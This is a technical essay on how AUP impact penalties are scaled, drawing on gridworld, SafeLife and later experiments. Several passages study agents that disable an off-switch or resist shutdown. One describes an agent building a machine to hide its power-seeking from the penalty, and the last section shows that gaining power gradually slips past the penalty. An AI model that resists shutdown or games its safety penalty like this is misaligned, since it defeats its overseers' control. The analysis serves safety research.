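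The penalty for moving grows quickly when the agent looks only a short way ahead. At γ = 0.5, no auxiliary value can exceed 2, and a single move can change it by 0.5, which is at least a quarter of its value. Turner and colleagues found in their experiments that low discount factors led to heavy penalties for moving, because the auxiliary values then depended mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings.

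Because the divisor changes as the agent acts, the total penalty also depends on how the agent splits up its work. Suppose it reduces an auxiliary value from 100 to 50. Doing so in one action has a scaled penalty of 0.5. In five actions of 10 each, the penalties are 10/100, 10/90, 10/80, 10/70 and 10/60, which add up to about 0.65, since each loss is a larger share of what remains. Splitting has the opposite effect on gains. Going from 50 to 100 in one action has a scaled penalty of 1, while the penalties for five equal steps add up to about 0.75. Ignoring discounting, the agent thus has a reason to reduce auxiliary values all at once and increase them gradually.

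### Changing the unit and the zero point

Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty independent of the auxiliary rewards' unit, but not of their zero point. Suppose γ is 0.99, Q(s,∅) is 10 and Q(s,a) differs from Q(s,∅) by 1, for a scaled penalty of 10%. If the designers add 0.1 to the auxiliary reward at every step, every auxiliary value rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, whatever the agent does. The difference is still 1, but Q(s,∅) is now 20, so the scaled penalty falls to 5%, even though the auxiliary goal and the action's effect on the world are the same.

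Doubling λ would make up for this if every state had the same auxiliary value. Suppose that in a second state Q(s,∅) is 100 and an action changes it by 10, which is also 10%. With the constant added, the penalty there is 10/110, or about 9%, compared with 5% in the first state, so no single λ can restore both to 10%. Doubling λ would also double the penalty for finishing the task, because losing all auxiliary value still counts as a loss of 100%.

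The 0-to-1 convention of the 2019 experiments also fixes the zero point, although giving the worst imaginable state a reward of 0 instead of 1 is arbitrary. The convention is harder to apply when a neural network produces the rewards. For the larger game world, Turner drew random weights between 0 and 1 and applied them to a network's compressed code for the screen. The weights are positive, but in networks of this kind the code can usually be negative. The auxiliary values could then be negative too, and SCALE might not stay above zero.

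### Dividing by the penalty of an action

The 2019 invariance result is that multiplying every auxiliary reward by c and adding b only multiplies the penalty by c. This seems to solve the problem if the divisor is also the penalty of some action, because the divisor is then also multiplied by c and the ratio doesn't change. The paperclip unit is such a penalty, but SCALE isn't.

The proof adds the same b/(1 − γ) to both auxiliary values being compared, which is correct if the agent collects b forever after either action. An action that ends the episode breaks this assumption because the agent stops collecting b. In general, adding b to the auxiliary reward raises an auxiliary value by b times the expected discounted number of remaining steps, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 if the agent continues forever and 0 if the episode has just ended.

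The table uses Q(s,∅) = 10 and γ = 0.99, and adds 0.1 per step until the episode ends. An ordinary action lowers the auxiliary value to 9, a mild reference action lowers it to 9.9, and an ending action lowers it to 0.

| Action | Divisor | Scaled penalty before | Scaled penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SCALE | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | Penalty of the mild action | 10 | 10 |
| Ending | SCALE | 1 | 1 |
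| Ending | Penalty of the mild action | 100 | 200 |

So the result fails for ending actions, which are the actions for which SCALE gives a stable answer. It also partly fails for any action that changes the chance of an ending. An action that makes the episode one percentage point more likely to end at once removes one discounted step from the agent's expected future. Adding 0.1 to the rewards then raises the penalty by 0.1, which equals the mild action's whole penalty. Multiplying the rewards causes no trouble in these cases, since zero times c is still zero.

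The result still holds if the designers treat the end of the episode as a state in which the agent stays forever and collects the constant. The ending action then lowers the auxiliary value from 20 to 10, and the penalty is 10 as before. Strictly, the result requires this treatment, because the proof transforms the reward in every state. But the designers then have to choose what reward an auxiliary function gives an agent that has finished or been switched off. The usual choice is zero, and it affects the penalty for every action that makes an ending more or less likely.

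Dividing by a mild action's penalty makes the result independent of the zero point, at least while nothing ends, but the designers no longer know in advance which values of λ stop the agent from working. In the table, finishing has a scaled penalty of 100, so an agent with a goal worth 1 finishes only if λ is below 0.01. A different mild action would give a different limit.

Another approach is to limit the range of the auxiliary values and not divide by anything that depends on the state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a penalty that averages the absolute changes in k auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1. One of them can be 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty then can't exceed 1, and no denominator can shrink to zero. The agent maximizes its task utility only after it has satisfied the safety terms, so it has less need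 for an exchange rate between impact and reward. For an agent that trades the two off with a single λ, a fixed range doesn't solve the problem of comparing a rich state with a poor one.

### One ratio or many

SCALE adds up the changes, adds up the auxiliary values, and divides one sum by the other. The designers could also scale each auxiliary function separately and then average the results. Suppose an action lowers one value from 100 to 90 and another from 1 to 0. The ratio of sums is

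(10 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.11

and the average of ratios is

(10/100 + 1/1)/2 = 0.55

With the ratio of sums, each goal counts in proportion to how much reward the agent can currently get from it. Completely losing the second goal barely affects the ratio, because the first has a hundred times the value. With the average, the two goals count equally.

The ratio of sums therefore stays the same if both auxiliary functions are multiplied by 10, but it can change if they are rescaled separately. If only the second is multiplied by 100, it falls from 100 to 0, and the ratio of sums rises from 0.11 to 110/200 = 0.55. The average of ratios is 0.55 before and after this change. The 2019 invariance result doesn't cover separate changes of unit, because it applies the same c and b to every function.

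This hardly matters for functions that give every state a random number from the same range, because their attainable values should be of similar size. It matters more for the kind of agent Turner and colleagues imagine at the end of their paper, which learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and carries all three value functions into a more ambitious job. If each widget is worth 50 points and an unbroken vase is worth 1, the ratio of sums will mostly protect widgets.

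The average has a weakness too, because it gives a goal the agent can hardly pursue as much weight as any other. A rise in one auxiliary value from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a 100% change, even though it may be smaller than the error in the agent's estimate. With ten functions, this alone adds 0.1 to the scaled penalty, as much as a 10% change in every auxiliary value. The ratio of sums is much less sensitive to such noise because the tiny value hardly affects either sum. The 1 − λ threshold is the same for both measures, since an agent that loses every auxiliary value has a scaled penalty of 1 on either.

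### When doing nothing leaves almost nothing

SCALE is calculated from the value of idling, so it becomes small when idling would be disastrous for the agent. This matters a lot in the 2019 off-switch example, where the agent has two steps to disable the switch and gets an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With γ = 0.99, staying on forever is worth 100.

At the first step, the agent loses nothing by waiting, because it can still disable the switch at the second. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as disabling the switch immediately, so the scaled penalty for disabling it is 0/100. At the second step, waiting is worth only the 1 that the agent collects before it is shut off, so the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 99/1. That is 99 times the penalty for losing every ability the agent has.

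Turner and colleagues give slightly different figures. They put the value of waiting at the first step at γ/(1 − γ) = 99, which makes the scaled penalty 1/99. This is correct if the agent earns nothing during the idle step. Under the same assumption, waiting at the second step is worth 0, so the scaled penalty is 100/0, which is undefined. Either way, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is about 0.01 or less, and an agent that looks one step ahead will disable it then.

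Their learning agent did this, leaving the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Above 1, reaching the goal is no longer worth anything to the agent, so it has no reason to stay on. The scaled penalty for touching the switch probably had little to do with its leaving the switch alone.

A shutdown that is only possible, and not certain, shows the effect of the denominator more clearly. Suppose there is a probability p that people will switch the agent off during the next step, and that the agent can prevent this. Acting leaves it with 100 and idling leaves it with 100(1 − p), if one ignores the reward for the idle step. The scaled penalty for preventing the shutdown is then

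100p / (100(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p)

which is the odds of a shutdown. It is 1 when p is 50%, 9 when p is 90% and 99 when p is 99%. For a safety measure this seems a good property, since the agent pays most for resisting when people are most determined to stop it.

The same arithmetic applies to a fire. If idling would let the fire destroy 99% of the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, putting it out has a scaled penalty of 99. With a fixed divisor of 100, the penalty would be 0.99, and a modest reward could outweigh it. An agent with SCALE as its divisor will let the fire burn unless the designers offer a very large reward for putting it out.

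Small denominators also magnify errors. Suppose the true value of idling is 1 and the value of acting is 100, so the scaled penalty should be 99. If the agent overestimates the value of idling by 0.5, the penalty comes out as 66, and if it underestimates it by 0.5, the penalty comes out as 199. With a denominator of 100, an error of 0.5 would change the scaled penalty by only about half a percent.

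One way to avoid both effects is to divide by Σᵢ Vᵢ(s), what the agent could attain from the current state if it acted at once. Idling can never be worth more than the best action, so this sum is at least as large as SCALE. No scaled penalty can then exceed 1, and at the second step of the example it would be 99/100. However, dividing by this sum weakens the deterrent against resisting an imminent shutdown. With either SCALE or this sum as the denominator, an agent that becomes more able has a larger denominator for everything it does later.

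### Comparing several steps ahead

The multi-step comparison corrects the penalty for the first step of the off-switch example. After several idle steps, an agent that disabled the switch is still on and has an auxiliary value of 100, while an agent that idled throughout is off and has a value of 0. The raw penalty for the first step is therefore 100 instead of 0 or 1.

The designers still have to decide what to divide by. SCALE as defined uses the value after a single idle step, which is 100, so the scaled penalty is 1. Taking the denominator from the end of the idle branch, to match the numerator, would mean dividing by zero. With the one-step denominator, disabling the switch is penalized as much as finishing the task. An agent that does both has a modified reward of 1 − 2λ, ignoring discounting and the cost of movement. By this arithmetic, it accepts shutdown if λ is above one half and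 resists if λ is below.

This fits the 2019 results. At λ = 0.67, planning agents that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment left the switch alone, while the one-step learner disabled it. Turner and colleagues report that the exact number of steps didn't matter, as long as there were enough for the relevant events to happen. The planners used the auxiliary values that the one-step agent had learned, so the difference came from the comparison and not from better estimates of those values.

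Looking ahead requires a model that can predict what happens when the agent idles, which the one-step learner doesn't need. It can also miss damage. Suppose the agent will certainly be switched off in five steps and can't prevent it. After nine idle steps, its auxiliary values are zero whether or not it has smashed the machines around it, so the multi-step comparison doesn't penalize smashing them. The one-step comparison handles this case better because, with five steps left, the agent's auxiliary values are small but so is SCALE, and an action that destroys 30% of what it could still do has a scaled penalty of 0.3. Turner's 2018 proposal computed an immediate and a long-term penalty and used the larger one. The same rule would work here, with the one-step penalty discouraging the agent from smashing the machines and the multi-step penalty discouraging it from interfering with the switch.

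## Whether one λ works across environments in experiments

If dividing the penalty works, a λ chosen in one environment should also work in the next. The first evidence on this comes from the 2019 gridworlds. Turner and colleagues built five small levels in which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. In four of the levels, it earns 1 point for reaching a goal cell. In the fifth, Offset, it earns 1 point for pushing a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase hits the wall at the end. Each level has one side effect that the reward ignores, and the experimenters subtract 2 points for it in a score hidden from the agent. The agent scores 1 for finishing without the side effect, 0 for doing nothing, and −1 for finishing with the side effect, so it loses twice as many points for being too reckless as for being too cautious.

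For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew new auxiliary reward functions at random, 30 by default, and trained the agent by Q-learning for 6,000 episodes. The agent acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes. After that, it chose four times out of five to take the action it currently estimated to be best. The defaults were λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, with SCALE as the divisor. The learning curves average 50 trials.

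The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome. The ordinary learner runs at λ = 0, the AUP learner compares actions one step ahead, and the AUP planner compares them nine steps ahead.

| Level | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | AUP learner, λ = 0.67 | AUP planner, λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
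| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The planner passes all five levels with a single λ, but this is a weaker test than it seems. The ordinary learner already passes Offset and Interference, so those levels only test whether the penalty creates bad incentives of its own. In Correction, the AUP learner fails because of its one-step comparison, and no λ up to 1 fixes this. Options and Damage are the only remaining levels where a λ that suited one might have been too small for the other, and both offer the same reward of 1 within 20 steps.

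### What the sweeps found

Turner and colleagues also varied λ, γ and the number of auxiliary functions for the AUP learner. In Options, the agent wedges the crate again when λ is small. The agent must also fail in Damage when λ is low enough, since it bumps into the person when λ is 0, but they single out only Options. No agent reaches a goal cell once λ exceeds 1, because ending the episode wipes out every auxiliary value. Offset has no goal cell and rescuing the vase doesn't end the episode, so there is no reason to expect the same limit there.

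In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said that the agent lets itself be shut down at many penalty levels. The 2019 learner allowed shutdown only at λ above 1, so he was probably thinking of agents that compare several steps ahead. The 2019 results cover the planner only at λ = 0.67.

The best γ for Options was about 0.996. Lower values heavily penalized every step, and values closer to 1 also hurt performance because the agent needed more experience to learn its auxiliary values. Lowering λ would make walking worthwhile again at a low γ, but it would shrink the penalty for wedging the crate by the same factor.

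The number of auxiliary functions caused fewer problems. About five were enough in Options, and adding more reduced side effects without hurting task performance. This is consistent with the purpose of SCALE, which lets a λ of 0.67 mean the same thing with 5 functions as with 30.

### Comparing penalties at one setting each

The 2019 paper also tested relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner and colleagues ran it at λ = 0.2, to match Krakovna's results, and ran the AUP planner at λ = 0.67. Relative reachability passed Options, Damage and Interference and failed Correction and Offset.

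The two values of λ aren't on a common scale. Relative reachability counts only losses, uses one auxiliary function for each state and caps each value at 1, so a λ of 0.2 could penalize side effects more or less heavily than 0.67 does in AUP. Passing a level at one λ shows that a method can solve it, but failing there is much weaker evidence that it can't, unless there is an argument that it would also fail at other values.

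A penalty that counts only losses is zero for disabling the switch, whatever λ is. In Offset, the agent compares the world with one in which it never acted and the vase broke. It is therefore penalized for as long as the vase is intact, and once it has its reward it puts the vase back. A smaller λ weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, while a different γ can. Krakovna and colleagues reported that relative reachability passes Offset when it doesn't discount, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect it to pass all five levels with AUP's no-op comparison and absolute values, so they attribute AUP's advantage here to those two choices.

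Testing AUP against a variant of itself at the same λ is fairer, though not entirely fair. The planner that counts only losses never has a larger penalty than the full version, and its penalty is smaller whenever an action raises some auxiliary value, so a λ of 0.67 is effectively a lighter weight in those cases. Sweeping λ for each method and plotting reward against side effects would avoid this problem. Otherwise, one method may look safer only because its penalty was weighted more heavily.

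### SafeLife, with no divisor

In their 2020 study, Turner and colleagues left the scaling term out. The agent's reward was

R(s,a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

where n is the number of auxiliary functions. The formula averages the penalty and divides it by nothing else, and since n was 1 in the main experiments, even the averaging did nothing.

The experiments took place in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for maintaining gray cells in marked areas in the three "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The grid also contains patterns of green cells that do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern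 adds about 4 to the score.

The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect training data for the network that compresses each view of the game into a single number, the auxiliary reward. It then learned its auxiliary values for a million steps and trained on the modified reward for the last 3.9 million, with γ at 0.97. During this last phase λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. Turner and colleagues explain that a slow rise lets the agent learn the task first and then look for ways to keep its reward with fewer side effects. If λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. The largest workable λ for a learning agent therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the environment.

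They compared this agent with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms without a penalty, and with a "naive" agent that is penalized for every cell that differs from its starting value. They tuned the settings only on append-still-easy, the easiest append task, and reused them on the other three. The two harder append tasks needed changes to training. Agents trained for an extra million steps on append-still, which has more green cells, and trained on append-still-easy before append-spawn, where yellow cells appear at random.

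| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% |

The same λ schedule never froze the agent, and it reduced side effects by a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on the task. The naive agent disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in prune-still-easy and append-still, but it earned less reward in every task and usually earned none in append-spawn.

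Some of the variation has little to do with λ. In append-still, the AUP agent got less reward than PPO and caused 63% as much damage, so raising λ would probably have reduced its reward further and lowering it would probably have caused more damage. In prune-still-easy, the agent matched PPO's reward but avoided only a quarter of PPO's damage, which suggests that λ could have been larger. Turner and colleagues didn't test this because they varied λ only in append-still-easy.

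That sweep used 15 runs for each setting, five on each of three sets of randomly generated levels. The last column below is the side-effect score divided by the reward.

| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no penalty) | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | n/a |

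At λ = 0.1, the agent keeps 98% of PPO's reward and causes about half the damage. Above 0.1, it earns less reward and causes less damage, but the damage per point of reward doesn't fall. At 5, it doesn't move. The smallest final value in the sweep was 0.1, so the results don't show how far λ could fall before side effects return, or whether a slightly lower value would have been better.

Results also vary between experiments at the same λ. On append-still-easy with the default settings, the AUP agent caused 28% as much damage as PPO in the main comparison and 52% in the sweep. This difference is about as large as some of the differences between tasks. The two experiments used different random levels, and Turner and colleagues report that results are sensitive to which levels the generator produces.

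### Was the divisor unnecessary?

Turner later commented that the SafeLife results had shown normalization to be unnecessary. He said he would probably remove it from the equations because such complications often aren't worth it. The results show that an agent can do well without normalization, but they leave open what SCALE would have done, because no SafeLife agent used it and several features of the experiment could have had the same effect as a divisor.

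The most obvious explanation is tuning. Dividing the penalty by a constant c and multiplying λ by c leaves the agent's reward unchanged, so anyone who picks λ by trial has already chosen a constant divisor. SCALE can only add an adjustment that varies by state. The SafeLife experiments are therefore evidence that one constant was good enough for all the states in these levels, which share the same rules, kinds of patterns and γ.

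The compression network probably helped too. It was a variational autoencoder, which is usually trained with a term that pulls its output towards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. This would keep the auxiliary reward at a similar size across runs without explicit normalization, but only roughly, because the unit still differed between trials.

Multiplying the auxiliary reward by 5 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 5, which cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1 in the sweep. The agent could therefore tolerate some variation in the unit, but a factor of 5 would have left it mostly standing still.

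The second AUP variant in the study is better evidence that the unit matters. It had no compression network and computed its auxiliary reward as a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken image of the screen. Turner and colleagues list its λ as 0.001, a hundredth of the final value for the main variant, even though both variants used the same game, tasks and formula. They don't explain the choice, but an auxiliary reward that adds up many pixels would naturally be larger than a single compressed number.

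Another sweep by Turner and colleagues supports Turner's view. They had the network compress each observation to 4, 16 or 64 numbers and added these up with random weights between 0 and 1, without adjusting λ. The sum of 64 numbers should vary several times as much as a single number, yet the agent still earned 25.6 points, against 30.9 with the default. But the longer codes were harder to learn from, and poorly learned auxiliary values may change less with the agent's actions, which would offset the larger unit.

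Adding auxiliary functions reduced the reward much more. With λ unchanged, the reward fell from 30.9 with one function to 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. The penalty is an average over the functions, so it shouldn't grow with their number, and a change in its scale doesn't obviously explain the drop. This surprised Turner and colleagues, since more functions had helped in the gridworlds, and they left the question open.

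They also trained agents on larger sets of levels without changing λ. The AUP agent's side effects rose from 52% of PPO's with 8 levels to 65% with 16, 73% with 32 and 78% when every episode used a new level. Its reward fell from 98% of PPO's to roughly 80%. They suspect a single number can't describe so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy. If so, rescaling the penalty wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the agent was both losing reward and causing more damage.

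### What stayed the same in both studies

Neither study changed the size of the primary reward while keeping the task the same. All five gridworlds offered a reward of 1. The SafeLife tasks offered different amounts of reward, plotted on scales that go up to 14 points in prune-still-easy and 35 in append-still-easy, but they also differed in many other ways. Setting λ = 0.1 reduced side effects least in prune-still-easy, which offered the least reward. If reward size had been the main influence, it should have produced the most caution there.

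The λ sweep indirectly suggests what a controlled test would find. Multiplying the reward and λ by the same number doesn't change the best policy, so dividing every reward in append-still-easy by 5 while keeping λ at 0.1 should lower the score by roughly the same proportion as the drop from 30.9 points to 12.1. Normalizing the auxiliary side wouldn't prevent this drop.

Neither study held λ fixed while making the agent more capable. The gridworld planner and learner both used 0.67, but they shared the same auxiliary values, so by that measure the planner could do no more in the world than the learner. None of the agents could acquire tools, energy or influence, so the experiments can't show whether a λ that suits a weak agent still suits a strong one.

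### Later penalties of the same kind

Two more recent experiments adapt the AUP penalty, and neither divides it by attainable utility. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, trained an agent on six layouts of a 7-by-5 grid containing large vats, some with a person trapped inside. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step and can smash vats. The penalty is the average loss of attainable utility over 30 random reward functions with values between 0 and 1. A bonus measures, with the same functions, how much an action improves the trapped person's position. With λ for the weight on the penalty and β for the weight on the bonus, the total reward is

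(R − λ · Penalty + β · Bonus) / ((λ + β)/2)

The denominator doesn't affect the trade-off because it is a constant that also divides the task reward. When the two weights are equal, the total is R/λ − Penalty + Bonus, so raising λ only shrinks the task reward.

Tong and colleagues tried several weights between 1 and 20, mostly with λ and β equal, and found nearly the same results in most layouts. A weight of 1 was too small in the two layouts without a trapped person, where the agent smashed vats to reach the goal sooner. The sweep measured how many vats survived in those two layouts and how many people the agent rescued in the others, but not how often the agent reached the goal. Where nobody needs rescuing, an agent that never moves gets a perfect score, so the sweep could detect a λ that was too small but not one that was too large. The similar results therefore don't establish that λ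 hardly matters above a certain point. All six layouts also used the same grid, the same range of auxiliary rewards and a γ of 0.99, which fixed the penalty's unit in advance.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, leave out the scaling term because they adjust λ while the agent is running. Their penalty adds up how much each of several scorers changes its rating between the proposed action and a cautious default. A scorer can be anything that outputs a number, such as an auxiliary value or a small language model's opinion. After each step, the designers observe a loss between 0 and 1 for the harm done, and λ changes according to

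new λ = old λ + η · (loss − target)

where η is a step size and the target is the average loss the designers will tolerate. With η = 0.1 and a target of 0.1, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when about one step in ten does harm. The average loss provably approaches the target or falls below it in the long run, provided that the default action does no harm and every other action has some penalty.

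If every rating were ten times as large, the right λ would be a tenth as large, and the rule would still reach it. But η would still be set for the old unit, so the same jump of 0.09 would restrain the agent ten times as strongly, and λ would swing more widely around the right value. Through the step size, the arbitrary unit therefore affects how smoothly the agent behaves, but not its long-run rate of harm.

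Overman and Bayati ran the method on two text adventure games whose choices are labeled for ethical violations, with ten runs of 100 steps per setting. A language model rated each choice from 0 to 10 for the task, and five smaller models rated it on the same scale for honesty, fairness and similar qualities. The table gives the highest λ that each run reached, averaged over the runs.

| Target rate of violations | Peak λ, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Peak λ, *Pendragon Rising* |
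|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 15% | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The two games needed similar values of λ, within about 45% of each other, and the differences between games are often no larger than those between runs of the same game. A common rating scale may largely explain this similarity, as the 0-to-1 convention did in the gridworlds. However, these are peak values, and λ may have settled lower.

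The rule also worked when the number of scorers changed. The penalty is a sum over scorers, so it is much larger with ten than with one, and λ fell to compensate. In separate tests with a target of 10%, the rate of harmful choices was 12.2% with one scorer and 9.7% with ten.

Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a fixed λ, in a 10-by-12 grid where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent has to cross the grid and does harm whenever it occupies a cell with animals. In summer, the agent with λ fixed at 0.2 did more harm than the adjusting agent, 88 against 61, although it stood still for longer stretches. In winter, the fixed-λ agent did much less harm, 19 against 55, but it visited only 19 cells, compared with 36 for the adjusting agent. Overman and Bayati conclude that no single λ suits both seasons.

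These figures come from one run of 70 steps per agent and season, and 0.2 was the only fixed λ tested. They also don't test a divisor, because the fixed-λ agent used the same undivided penalty. SCALE wouldn't have been a valid divisor, since the auxiliary rewards were minus the number of animals, which makes the sum of the auxiliary values negative. Dividing by the sum's absolute value might have made matters worse, because if there were twice as many animals everywhere, the penalty and the divisor would both double, and the agent would be no more careful in a crowded summer than in an empty winter.

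## Dividing by the reward the agent could attain, and what happens as it becomes more able

None of these experiments let an agent become much more capable than it was at the start. In 2020 Turner considered an agent that can instantly work out the best plan for any reward function, a case where a large gain in capability is the main danger. He changed the goal that the penalty tracks, which also changed the divisor.

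### Tracking the agent's own reward

Suppose the only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each step on which the agent is switched on. Gaining resources or preventing a shutdown raises the agent's attainable survival, so a change in attainable survival seems to measure power well. Turner pointed out that a very capable agent could get around this by building a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent starts to optimize for survival, limits it to the survival it could have expected anyway. Its attainable survival then stays constant and the penalty stays at zero, however much power it gains for its actual task.

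His remedy was to use the primary reward R as the auxiliary reward. The agent seeks power to collect more R, and it can't get better at collecting R without raising its attainable R. The agent actually maximizes a modified reward, but this is R minus a penalty, so the agent can never attain more of it than of R. Its attainable modified reward therefore can't grow without limit while its attainable R stays fixed.

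Turner had already suggested the idea in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, summarizing it as "gain utility, while also not changing your ability to gain utility". He suspected that the content of the auxiliary functions hardly matters for advanced agents, because power helps with nearly all of them.

The change gives up most of the protection against ordinary damage. If the task has nothing to do with a crate, wedging the crate in a corner leaves attainable R unchanged and incurs no penalty, whereas the random functions used in 2019 would have penalized it. One commenter described an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape, provided the pandemic didn't help it design more viruses. Turner agreed that the method is unsuitable for worlds like SafeLife, but defended it for superintelligent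 agents based on a conjecture that catastrophes come from agents seeking power. The commenter wasn't convinced, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war doesn't require anyone to take over the world.

### The penalty with and without immediate reward

Putting R into the formula from 2019 gives the penalty

λ · |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)| / Q_R(s,∅)

Q_R(s,a) includes the reward for action a itself, so this version penalizes the agent for earning anything. Suppose a coin worth 1 is available now and will be gone next step, the agent's prospects from the next step onwards are worth 10 either way, and γ is 0.99. Taking the coin is worth 1 + 9.9 = 10.9 and idling is worth 9.9, so the scaled penalty is 1/9.9, or about 0.1, although the coin gives the agent no power at all. Turner therefore compares only what the agent could attain from the next state onwards:

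λ · |E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)]| / Q_R(s,∅)

Here s′ is the state after action a, s″ is the state after idling, and E is the expected value. For the coin, both values are 10 and the penalty is zero.

Without the immediate reward, nothing discourages the agent from collecting as much reward as it can in a single step, so dropping it is safe only if that behavior is safe. Dropping it also brings back the penalty for finishing. If a goal gives a reward of 1, ends the episode, and will still be there next step, the agent can attain nothing more after reaching it but can still attain 1 after idling. The scaled penalty is then 1/0.99, slightly more than 1, whereas it would have been 0.01 with the immediate reward included. Turner later removed this effect by counting only increases in attainable reward, which makes no difference to the gains discussed below.

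The divisor also no longer serves its original purpose, because there are no separate auxiliary rewards whose arbitrary unit it has to cancel. Instead, it makes the choice of λ depend on the unit of R. Without a divisor, multiplying R by 10 would multiply both the reward and the penalty by 10, and the same λ would produce the same behaviour. Dividing makes the penalty a ratio, so λ is again an amount of primary reward and the designers have to multiply it by 10 too.

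The divisor can also be negative. If a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 for every step until then, an agent with γ = 0.99 that is more than about 70 moves from the goal has a negative attainable reward, and dividing by it turns the penalty into a bonus. The divisor does express change as a share of what the agent can already do, but Turner found this measure inadequate.

### Why a more able agent pays less

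Q_R(s,∅) increases as the agent becomes more powerful, so the same absolute gain produces a smaller penalty. In Turner's example, 1 is the most reward the agent could ever attain. A rise in attainable reward from 0.5 to 0.9 is a change of 0.4/0.5, or 80%, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is a change of 0.09/0.9, or 10%, so the second rise gets an eighth of the penalty. Turner thinks an agent could manage the first rise by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, while the second, more dangerous rise probably involves taking power away from people.

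The divisor accounts for the smaller part of this difference. Without it, the penalties would be 0.4λ and 0.09λ, a ratio of 4.4, and the divisor multiplies that ratio by 1.8. The ratio of 4.4 comes from the ceiling on attainable reward, near which even enormous gains in power raise attainable reward only slightly. Turner similarly notes that locking a superintelligent agent in a box would barely reduce what it could eventually attain, so its attainable reward may never change much in absolute terms unless it is actually shut down.

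With λ = 0.7, the agent would make the wrong choice in both cases. The rise from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 0.4 in later reward and has a penalty of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the agent rejects it. The rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth 0.09 and has a penalty of 0.07, so the agent accepts it. This calculation ignores the one-step delay and assumes the agent can collect the extra reward afterwards without further penalty.

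The same comparison works for a gain of any size g. The gain is worth g and its penalty is λg/Q_R(s,∅), so g cancels out and the agent accepts the gain if Q_R(s,∅) is greater than λ. Under this divisor, λ is therefore a threshold on the reward the agent can attain. Below it, the agent rejects every gain considered on its own, and above it, the agent accepts every gain, including complete control.

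Leaving out the divisor doesn't fix the design. The penalty for a gain of g would then be λg, so the agent would accept every gain if λ is below 1 and reject every gain if λ is above 1, however able it is. This supports another objection from the commenter who gave the virus example, who expected an agent with a penalty on its own reward to either do nothing or maximize the reward, depending on λ.

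### Growing a hundredfold in one step or many

Turner didn't calculate the total penalty for an agent that increases its ability in stages, but the calculation is short. If an agent can currently attain a reward of 1 and a single action raises this to 100, the scaled penalty is (100 − 1)/1 = 99, so the agent loses 99λ. If its attainable reward instead grows by 1% at a time, each step has a penalty of 0.01λ, because the divisor grows too. Growing a hundredfold takes about 463 steps, so the total is about 4.6λ.

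| Number of equal steps | Growth per step | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900% | 99λ |
| 2 | 900% | 18λ |
| 10 | 58% | 5.8λ |
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7λ |
| 463 | 1% | 4.6λ |

As the steps become smaller, the total penalty approaches λ · ln 100, where ln is the natural logarithm. SCALE also favours gradual gains, but the logarithm shows how much they can reduce the penalty when the growth is large. If λ is 10, growing from 1 to 100 in one step is worth 99 and has a penalty of 990, so the agent doesn't do it. In steps of 1%, the total penalty is about 46, so an agent that plans the whole sequence goes ahead, even though the early steps would not be worth taking by themselves.

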